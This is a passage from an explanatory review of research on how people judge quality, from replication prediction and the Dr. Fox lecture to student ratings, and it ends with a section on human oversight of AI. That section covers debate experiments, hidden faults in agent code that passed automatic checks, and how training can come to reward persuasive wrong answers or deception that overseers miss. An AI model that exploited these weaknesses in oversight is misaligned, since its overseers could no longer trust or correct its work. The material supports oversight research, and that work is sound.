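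The hypotheses in real psychology journals may resemble those in the surprising column. Dreber and colleagues estimated from the market prices that the typical hypothesis in their 44 studies had only a 9 per cent chance of being true before anyone tested it. Hoogeveen's participants rightly doubted, for example, a finding that people become less religious after looking at a picture of Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker*. The study's lead author later called it "outright silly".

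Plausibility would be less useful for predicting replication if journals stopped publishing implausible claims. It can also mislead, because many real discoveries seemed ridiculous at first, as the British Psychological Society notes.

Language models can also predict results, and it is similarly unclear what they rely on. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results. The models chose the real version 81 per cent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 per cent. The same year, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the effects in 70 survey experiments, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects. Models trained on a great deal of research may be better than any person at identifying which results are typical. But Luo's study treated the published result as correct, and that result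 might fail to replicate, so a model could score well by predicting the same mistakes that researchers tend to make.

### When plausibility and evidence conflict

Laypeople can't always rely on the statistics when a claim sounds unlikely. Among those who saw only the descriptions, a 1978 study by Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati on how people judge similarity ranked fourth from the bottom of the 27. Among those who also saw the Bayes factor, it ranked fourteenth from the bottom, presumably because the original evidence looked strong. The study failed to replicate, so the lower ranking was more accurate. But three other studies rose even further with the Bayes factor, and two of them replicated.

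Sometimes a finding fails to replicate even though neither its plausibility nor the original evidence gave reason to doubt it. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, the researchers' own summary of their work, describes a study by Anderson and colleagues in which people who compared themselves with someone whom everyone respected and liked reported lower well-being than people who compared themselves with someone unpopular. This sounds reasonable, and both groups of laypeople ranked the study among the eight most likely to replicate, but it did not replicate.

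A study that fails to replicate may have no flaw to find, because even a careful study can produce a false result by chance, and nothing in the paper will show it. Predicting replication is therefore a different skill from finding errors, and journal reviewers often miss even errors that researchers have planted. Hoogeveen's participants only answered "yes" or "no" and stated their confidence, so a correct "no" doesn't show that they noticed a problem with the study.

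Researchers could test whether laypeople can judge a study's method, and not only the plausibility of its claim, by describing the same claim to everyone but varying the method. For example, some people could be given a study with 20 participants and others one with 2,000. Until someone does this, the evidence supports using a crowd of laypeople to decide which of many findings to check first, but it gives much less reason to trust one layperson's verdict on one paper.

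## Surface cues in judgements of teaching and explanations

Researchers can find out what a judgement depends on by changing one feature of the work and keeping the rest the same. Studies that do this with lectures and explanations have mostly varied surface cues, which are features such as fluency, length or jargon that are easy to perceive and that people may use in place of quality. People may be using such cues when they pick the winner of a piano competition from silent video, or predict whether a study will replicate from how plausible its claim sounds.

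Relying on a surface cue can be sensible. A lecturer who speaks with energy may also have prepared well, and someone who knows a lot about a subject can usually say more about it. Experiments deliberately separate the cue from quality, so they can show that people rely on the cue, but not how often it misleads them in ordinary life.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested whether a good enough performance could make up for a lecture's complete lack of content. According to *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977), they expected even experienced students to feel satisfied that they had learned something from an impressive lecture that was irrelevant, contradictory and meaningless.

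Researchers hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, called him Dr. Fox and gave him an impressive false biography. He gave an hour-long talk on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about, followed by a half-hour discussion. According to Armstrong (1980), the talk consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. Three audiences, 55 people in all, heard it, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. In a questionnaire afterwards, they described the talk as clear and stimulating, and none of them realized that it was nonsense.

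The study had no control group that heard either a sound lecture on the same subject or the same nonsense from a dull speaker, so we can't tell how much the actor's manner raised the ratings. Audiences may give polite ratings to nearly every guest speaker. The listeners who called the talk stimulating weren't necessarily wrong, since a talk can be stimulating without teaching anything, but those who called it clear must have been wrong.

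The listeners were highly educated, but not in game theory. The study therefore suggests that expertise in one field doesn't protect people from nonsense in another, though a mathematician might have noticed the problem within minutes.

### Varying content and delivery separately

Ware and Reed Williams made the missing comparisons in 1975. They showed each of 207 students one of several lectures, which varied in how much content they covered and how "seductive" the delivery was. The students then rated the lecture and took a 26-question test on it.

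According to the abstract, which Discover reprints, students learned more from lectures with more content and gave higher ratings to seductive lectures. When the delivery was dull, they rated lectures with more content higher, but when it was seductive, their ratings didn't depend on the content.

The students could apparently notice missing content, since they did so when the speaker was dull. A lively speaker may have distracted them from it. Or they may have liked the lively lectures so much that their ratings were already near the top of the scale, leaving little room to reward better content.

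However, students also scored higher on the test after a seductive lecture, possibly because they paid more attention. Students who prefer a lively lecturer are therefore partly right that they will learn more from one.

In *Educational seduction* (1982), Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry reviewed this experiment and others like it. Expressive delivery had a large effect on ratings and a small effect on test scores, while content had a small effect on ratings and a large effect on test scores. The size of these effects depends on how much the researchers varied the lectures. Real lecturers range from very dull to very lively, but few leave out most of the material. If content hardly varies between real lecturers, ratings that don't reflect it will do less harm than the experiments suggest. The experiments tested students, so they don't show whether people who already knew the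 subject would have noticed the missing material.

### Enjoying a lecture and believing one has learned

In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed new groups of students the video from the original study and also asked them whether they had learned anything.

Peer and Babad found that all their groups enjoyed the lecture, as in 1973, but the students didn't believe they had learned from it. This weakens the usual lesson drawn from the 1973 study, since people can praise a speaker while knowing they learned nothing. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, part of a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

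The headline of Kurtz (2014), *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, overstates this result. Students who think a lecture was brilliant but too difficult for them will also say they learned little. To show that students can spot nonsense, researchers would have to compare these students' answers with those of students who heard an equally difficult lecture that made sense.

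### Whether students learn more from instructors they rate highly

Universities use student ratings of instructors to decide whom to hire and promote, so many researchers have checked the ratings against what students learn. The best studies use large courses with several sections, each taught by a different instructor, where all students take the same final exam. Researchers compare the sections' average ratings and exam scores to see whether sections with higher-rated instructors scored higher on the exam.

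In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 41 such studies covering 68 courses, according to MindEdge's *Do Student Ratings Really Matter?*, and found a correlation of 0.43 between instructor ratings and learning. Defenders of student ratings relied on this figure for over thirty years. In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reanalysed Cohen's studies together with later ones and concluded that ratings and learning are not related. Campus Morning Mail's *It's the learning not the liking that matters* quotes their explanation that the earlier result came from small samples and publication bias. Large studies showed little or no correlation.

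The samples are small because each section counts as one observation, however many students it has. A course with 300 students in five sections gives only five pairs of averages. With so few pairs, even two unrelated things will usually seem related. If journals published only the studies that happened to find a positive correlation, ratings and learning would seem related in the published research even if they had nothing to do with each other.

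| Sections in each study | Average published correlation if the true correlation is zero |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.11 |

The figure for five sections is almost the same as Cohen's. Journals are rarely this selective, and not all of Cohen's studies were that small, so the example shows only that chance and selective publication could have produced much of his result. Giving more weight to large studies corrects for this, because chance affects them less.

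The absence of a correlation doesn't prove that students can't recognize good teaching, because a section's exam average is a poor measure of the teaching. Suppose each section has 25 students, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Section averages will then vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 points, depending on which students are in each section. If the instructors' own effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, teaching accounts for only a fifth of the variance in section averages. By the formula for the limit on validity, even if students judged teaching perfectly, their ratings would correlate at only 0.45 with section averages. An observed correlation of 0.1 would then correspond to a weak true correlation of about 0.22.

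### What happens in the next course

Students usually choose their own courses, so a popular professor may attract better students. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by using data from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. The academy also required follow-on courses, so Carrell and West could see whether what the students had learned was still useful later.

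Students whose professors had better ratings did better in the current course, but the ratings were poor predictors of how the same students did in follow-on courses. In mathematics, students whose professors were especially good at raising first-course results did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of professors with more experience and higher academic rank did worse at first but better later.

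One explanation is that some professors teach mainly what the exam will cover. Students can see that this helps them, and rate it highly. They can't yet see that it leaves them less prepared for the next course, because they haven't taken it. If so, they were judging one real part of the teaching fairly well and missing another that shows only later. Alternatively, students may just be grateful for high marks.

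Either explanation could hold even if the students are sensible. They would need to know some engineering to notice that a mathematics course leaves out something they will need for it. A colleague who teaches the later course might notice, but Carrell and West didn't compare students' ratings with colleagues' ratings, so we can't tell from their study whether expertise would help.

### Feeling of learning and measured learning

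*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) tested whether students in introductory physics courses could tell how much they had learned from a class. It compared lectures by experienced and highly rated instructors with active classes, in which students worked on problems in groups and then received feedback from the instructor. Both kinds of class used the same content and handouts. The researchers assigned students at random, and according to ANU's *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning*, each student took one class of each kind.

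A test showed that students learned more in the active classes, but they felt that they had learned more from the lectures. If they had chosen between the two methods based on that feeling, they would have chosen the one that taught them less.

Louis Deslauriers told The Hechinger Report that students who hear a superstar lecturer feel that they are learning, but won't remember the lecture an hour later. In interviews, students complained that the active classes felt disjointed and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Students may take the ease of following a fluent lecture as a sign of understanding, while struggling with a problem feels like failure even when they are learning from it.

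Peer and Babad's students, who weren't fooled, had an easier task. They only had to tell whether they had learned anything at all, whereas the physics students had learned something in both classes and had to tell which had taught them more. The physics students were also probably more used to lectures, so they may have disliked the active classes partly because these were unfamiliar.

All the physics students were beginners, so the experiment doesn't show whether more advanced students would have judged their learning more accurately. Students had rated the expert lecturers highly, which again suggests that high ratings don't identify the method that works best.

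### Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

Ratings of a whole course depend on many things, but with short written explanations, researchers can control nearly everything the reader sees. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) described 18 psychology findings and gave people good or bad explanations of them.

One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation only repeated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they themselves know. Half the explanations also mentioned that brain scans had linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge,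 which adds nothing to either explanation.

The researchers tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations higher than bad ones. Irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Experts also found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

Expertise therefore removed the effect in this study, but taking a class did not. The experts may have differed from the novices in other ways, such as age or general education. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* praises the paper but warns readers not to believe it just because it confirms what they already thought.

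The effect on laypeople has held up fairly well. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants found a mild but highly significant effect. Longer explanations can also seem better, but Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that neuroscience and length each independently raised satisfaction. In an experiment described in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people who compared a good explanation directly with a bad one usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

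### Experts who ignore the neuroscience

Someone can ignore a misleading cue and still miss what is wrong with the explanation. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) separated these two abilities in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. In their online experiment, 430 people rated explanations from −3 to 3. The participants ranged from people who hadn't finished secondary school to 51 lecturers, professors and other researchers with a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field.

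As in the original study, people with less expertise rated explanations higher when they contained irrelevant neuroscience. The effect shrank as expertise increased, and experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained the neuroscience. But Väth and colleagues found no reliable sign that experts separated good explanations from bad ones better than other people did. Some experts gave 2 or 3 points to a bad explanation that only repeated the result.

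Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small difference. Under the researchers' statistical model, a reader would rate a good explanation above a bad one only about six times in ten, counting ties as half. Ratings also varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations, so some of the "good" explanations may not have been very good.

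Experts did better in an earlier study, *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), which tested 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy. Väth and colleagues report that these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. Given the spread of ratings in that study, an expert would rate a good explanation above a bad one about eight times in ten. The two studies used different explanations, and Väth and colleagues had only 51 people at the highest level of expertise, so they could have missed a moderate advantage. Experts probably judge explanations somewhat better than laypeople, but there is stronger evidence that they ignore irrelevant neuroscience.

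Väth's colleague Julia Fischer had also used the curse-of-knowledge example in her lectures for years. A total of 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version between 2008 and 2022, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

These students were less satisfied with the good explanation when it contained irrelevant neuroscience, much like the experts in the original study. They were studying a science but weren't neuroscientists, and they rated only one example. The pattern became clear only after about 400 students had taken part, and results varied so much between classes that an experiment with just one class could easily have led to a different conclusion.

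### Other sciences and pictures of brains

If people find neuroscience impressive because it sounds more fundamental than psychology, chemistry should have the same effect in explanations of biology. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor reported in 2016 that it does. According to Ammerman's University of Pennsylvania article about the study, people preferred explanations with information from a more basic science, even when that information was irrelevant. People who knew more science were better at telling good explanations from bad ones.

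Later researchers haven't always found this effect. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that failed to reproduce it. An earlier version of this work, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), also found no difference between political and non-political topics. The evidence that irrelevant science impresses laypeople is therefore stronger for neuroscience than for other sciences.

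The evidence that brain images make explanations more persuasive is even weaker. In 2008 McCabe and Castel reported that a brain image made a description of research more convincing. Farah and Hook reviewed the evidence in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (2013) and found little support for the idea that brain images have undue influence. They point out that a brain image conveys information, which is a legitimate reason to find it persuasive. The other study people cite for the effect, by Weisberg and colleagues, used text without pictures.

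Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested text and pictures together in a series of experiments with 385 students. Irrelevant neuroscience in the text raised ratings of both good and bad explanations, but adding brain images made no further difference. Since brain images seem to have little effect on laypeople, expertise could do little to reduce that effect.

The claim that people are misled by brain pictures spread quickly, perhaps because it sounded plausible and two scientific papers supported it. Many scientists repeated it.

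### Texts that are easy to read

Easy language can persuade readers, as jargon can. In *The seduction of easiness* (2012), Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople scientific arguments in either easy or difficult language. Readers of the easy version agreed with the claims more and were more willing to rely on their own judgement without asking an expert. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer and colleagues found much the same with real articles about health, some written for the public and others for experts.

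Clear writing sometimes helps people judge a claim, because readers who can follow an argument may notice a gap in it. But an easy text often leaves out complications, such as conflicting studies or doubts about the method. Like the student in a smooth lecture, a reader who understands everything on the page may wrongly conclude that they understand the subject.

Scharrer's participants were all laypeople, so her experiments don't show whether expertise removes the effect. Expertise seems likely to help, since someone who knows the field can fill in the complications that an easy text leaves out. Such a text should be less likely to mislead a doctor reading about a familiar disease than to mislead the patient.

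Readability may explain why the finding seems to contradict the research on irrelevant neuroscience, where technical language made explanations more satisfying. A sentence about frontal lobe circuits is easy to read even if the reader doesn't know what the circuits do, so an explanation that includes one can seem both scientific and clear, while a page full of unexplained terms is hard to read. Väth and colleagues cite research suggesting that plain information communicates science better than pompous language.

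### Longer explanations by AI

Length is one of the simplest cues. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that included an empty label. Molière made fun of such labels in a play where a doctor says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether length affects how much people trust answers from AI. They showed 301 participants answers from three language models, all since replaced by better ones, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer.

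The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right one received the higher estimate. Guessing gives a score of 0.50. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.59 or 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The internal confidence thus contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

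In a second experiment, participants saw either a long explanation, a short one, or just the answer with a phrase such as "I am sure". For one of the models, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People believed the answer more when the explanation was longer. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that is probably due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy.

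Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better than the others at judging the answers, but as in Dreber's survey, self-rated expertise may not be real expertise. On multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and were right about as often as the model. Few of them can have known much about subjects such as professional-level medicine or law. Someone who already knew the answer could presumably have ignored the length of the explanation.

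Experts can also mistake length for quality. Steyvers and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, in which people involved in a leading machine-learning conference rated reviews of scientific papers. Some saw the original reviews, and others saw versions the researchers had padded with useless text. The padded versions received higher ratings. These raters knew the field and wrote reviews themselves, so being able to produce a good review didn't stop them from favouring padded ones.

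A cue can also help people if it carries information. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" attached to doubtful answers. In these cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers didn't improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who rejected the model's choice and picked another were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. A reader who correctly suspects that an answer is wrong still has to know something about the subject to find a better one.

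## What the evidence implies for people overseeing more capable AI

AI companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches models to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. People also approve AI work after training, for example when a programmer accepts code from an agent, an AI system that carries out a whole task by itself. In both cases, the overseer may be approving work they couldn't have done.

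### Whether checking is easier than doing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop this kind of training, thinks checking work is usually easier than doing it, as the argument from search suggests. If he is right, people have more reason to hand difficult research, including AI safety research, to AI systems and check the results.

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, thinks people are much worse at checking than this plan requires. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says that if he thoroughly researched an ordinary thing in his house, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he thinks he would usually find it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Companies have little reason to fix faults that customers don't notice. He expects research delegated to AI to have similar unnoticed faults, because people won't know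 what to look for.

This is Wentworth's general impression, and he concedes that testing it would be costly. A commenter reports the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever design choices.

Wentworth attributes to Christiano the belief that checking is generally easy, but people who share Christiano's view also object that they claim only that it is easier than doing the work. Someone who overlooks a fault in a refrigerator would have even more trouble building a better one. The difference matters because a task might take 1,000 hours to do and 100 to check, and an overseer with one hour could do neither.

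Peer reviewing a paper takes far less work than running the study, but when researchers planted errors in medical papers, reviewers missed most of them.

Wentworth answers that one property people can't check for, such as a tendency to deceive its developers, may be enough to make a powerful AI system dangerous. His critics reply that developers can learn from the kinds of deception they do detect and change how they train the system. That helps only if those kinds resemble the ones developers can't detect.

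### A program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth gives an example in which doing is easier than checking. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, such as one that just prints "hello". But no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. To know whether it halts, someone would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

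A commenter on the post who thinks checking is usually easier compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is so close to six inches that it is hard to measure, the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, an overseer who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for a simpler one.

This works when overseers know that they can't tell. Wentworth replies that an adversary would look for programs that make the overseer falsely confident. He adds that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. The commenter answers that delegation is useful if overseers have a meaningful chance of catching a problem, and that they can have other AI systems look for faults. A fault is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, as with the knight's capture that refutes the sacrifice in Légal's trap.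 The commenter cites a contest for writing malicious programs that look innocent, where laypeople can quickly recognize the trick after someone explains it.

Another commenter points out that confirming faults one at a time doesn't tell an overseer when none are left. Wentworth argues that if some faults were too hard for people to recognize even when shown them, people would rarely learn that they existed. Someone who claims to have found a security hole in software can prove it by breaking in through it, but nobody can test a claimed fault in a ten-year research plan that way.

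### Research that experiments can't check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers which parts of AI safety research people could check if AI systems did the work. He compares three kinds of research:

| Kind of research | Example | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Making a model better at predicting text | They measure whether the score improved |
| Normal science | Finding out what makes a model cheat on tests | They run further experiments, sometimes with the help of mathematics |
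| Conceptual research | Working out how a future AI system might become dangerous | They think and argue about it |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a weak record of evaluating conceptual research, where disagreements can last indefinitely. He suggests automating experimental safety research first and using it to develop better ways of checking other safety research. Some conceptual questions also become testable as AI improves, but the test comes too late if people have already had to rely on the answer.

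He also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. People who read a colleague's paper usually have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to do sound research, but they may have less reason to believe this of an AI system. They can look at the system's track record instead, as Goldman recommends for laypeople choosing between experts. However, that record will come mostly from tasks people can check, and a system that is reliable on those may behave differently on others.

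### Less expert people judging AI answers

To test whether people can oversee an AI system that knows more than they do, researchers need questions whose answers the researchers know but the overseers don't. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people 100 multiple-choice questions, either from specialized exams or about a long story that they had five minutes to read. On their own, participants answered 57 per cent of the exam questions and 49 per cent of the story questions correctly. When they could chat with an unreliable AI assistant, they scored up to 36 percentage points higher than they did alone and about 10 points higher than the assistant did alone, so they must have noticed some of its mistakes. But the results come from only four people per task, and the researchers excluded one person from each group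 who, working alone, outscored the AI.

Michael and colleagues studied advisers who, unlike the assistant, sometimes tried to mislead. Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read. In one version, a single adviser who had read the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In the other, two advisers debated, each defending one answer. They could show the judge short quotations from the story.

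With human advisers, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser. When GPT-4 played the advisers, debate had no advantage. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have been good enough at arguing or deceiving for debate to help.

Relying on a single AI adviser can become more dangerous as the adviser gets better. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result.

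More recent experiments have used judges with mistaken beliefs about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1 per cent of the time with the help of a debate. AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

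| What participants did | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it in a group | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate; researchers then combined their answers by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but it didn't make them reliable. Judging by the percentages, the second row covers 92 people, and the same number of coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in eleven. These people also started well below those who had a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. Group discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was already 63.0 per cent before it began.

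According to Carro and colleagues, earlier debates helped judges most consistently when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. A quotation from a story gives the judge evidence to rely on. In the 2026 experiment, the judges had only the arguments, as overseers often will.

There is less evidence on written criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a critic's argument helps a judge assess a proposed answer, but the judges are AI models, so it doesn't show how much people would benefit. The effect of debate may also vary between AI judges. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent when the researchers gave it no starting beliefs, but made several other models less accurate.

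*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### Experts reviewing AI work

Programmers already check AI work routinely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were hidden, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement. Participants could read the code, run it and ask the agent questions.

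| Self-rated skill in Python | People | Hidden faults they fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Better programmers caught more of the agent's mistakes, as the dual-burden account predicts, though the groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Even the advanced programmers missed more than 40 per cent of the faults. When people missed a fault, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases, so they would usually have seen no reason to send the code back.

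In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 in model credits. The papers' original authors, who were especially well qualified to judge because they had worked on the same questions, graded the agents' write-ups and firmly rejected both. They complained, for example, that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

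The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Their verdicts also don't show that a judge needs to have done the research. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Much like Sadler's students, they got good criticism but couldn't use it to produce good research. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models may do better.

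As AI gets better at research, overseers will have to make finer distinctions, and experts don't always agree on these. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate 21 AI-written research plans on a seven-point scale. The reliability of a single rating was −0.15, so the experts agreed no better than chance. Yet their scores for the same plan differed by only 0.67 points on average. All the plans addressed the same task, and if they were about equally good, there were few differences in quality for the experts to detect.

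*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) covers a more varied set of 98 proposals, half by people and half by AI, but experts' novelty ratings still correlated at only 0.26 with other experts' ratings of the same proposals. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that two experts comparing pairs of proposals agreed on which was more original in 13 of 15 cases. Choosing the better of two may be easier than giving a score, but 15 pairs are too few to be sure.

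Experts also disagree about what matters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study in which scientists assessed comments from human and AI reviews of scientific papers. Two scientists assessing the same comment agreed about whether it was correct 86 per cent of the time, but they would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time by chance because they considered most comments correct. They agreed 60 per cent of the time when rating a comment's significance on three levels.

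### When findings about human judges apply to AI

Human judges do best when they have an independent criterion, such as a game's result. People overseeing AI sometimes have one too, but it may cover only part of what they need to know. The hidden faults in the agent's code had passed the automatic checks, and participants who relied on those checks missed the faults. Some work has no such criterion. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) reports that four human reviewers rated one-page research plans by AI about as highly as plans by people. Nobody carried out the plans as part of the study, so the ratings can't show which would have worked.

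Feedback seems to help overseers as it helps chess players. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden faults before seeing their results and 51 per cent afterwards, although practice may explain part of this. But their alertness didn't last. They fixed half of the hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If this is typical, a system that is nearly always right will leave its overseers poorly prepared for its rare mistakes. Michael's judges learned the right answer after every debate, which few overseers can expect.

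Splitting work into steps, such as the lines of a proof, lets people check parts of something they couldn't have produced themselves. But Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory this way, even with AI systems debating it for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also calls it unclear whether such methods work for research tasks that are hard to supervise. Checking every step also won't reveal omissions, such as an experiment nobody thought to run.

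Several judges are better than one only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose 25 people vote and their errors are independent. If each has a 58 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right nearly 80 per cent of the time. If each has a 41 per cent chance, as the participants in Carro's experiment had before they read the debate, the majority will be right less than 20 per cent of the time. An AI system that can mislead most people will therefore mislead a large panel more often than it misleads a single judge.

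The hardest condition to meet is probably that the judge's ability be close to the maker's. The weak graders at Cornell could roughly rank tests that were better than their own, but the test-takers were fellow Cornell students. In Michael's experiment, the same 19 people served as both debaters and judges, so the debaters knew more about the story but weren't more intelligent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study of four games, including debate and a search for malicious code, in which every method of oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. People who can judge today's systems well may therefore be unable to do the same for more capable ones.

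In the human studies, most of the people whose work was assessed were also not trying to mislead the judges. AI training can reward misleading work even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an overseer approves 90 per cent of right answers, 10 per cent of clumsy wrong answers and 90 per cent of persuasive wrong answers, perhaps because the persuasive ones come with long explanations. If one wrong answer in ten is persuasive, the overseer will approve 18 per cent of wrong answers. If training on the overseer's approval raises the persuasive share to nine in ten, the overseer will approve 82 per cent of wrong answers, despite judging each kind of answer as well as before.

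Developers could test for this by planting known errors in AI work, as the medical journals did with papers, and repeating the test as training continues. But errors that a person thought of may be easier to notice than errors that survived training because overseers missed them.
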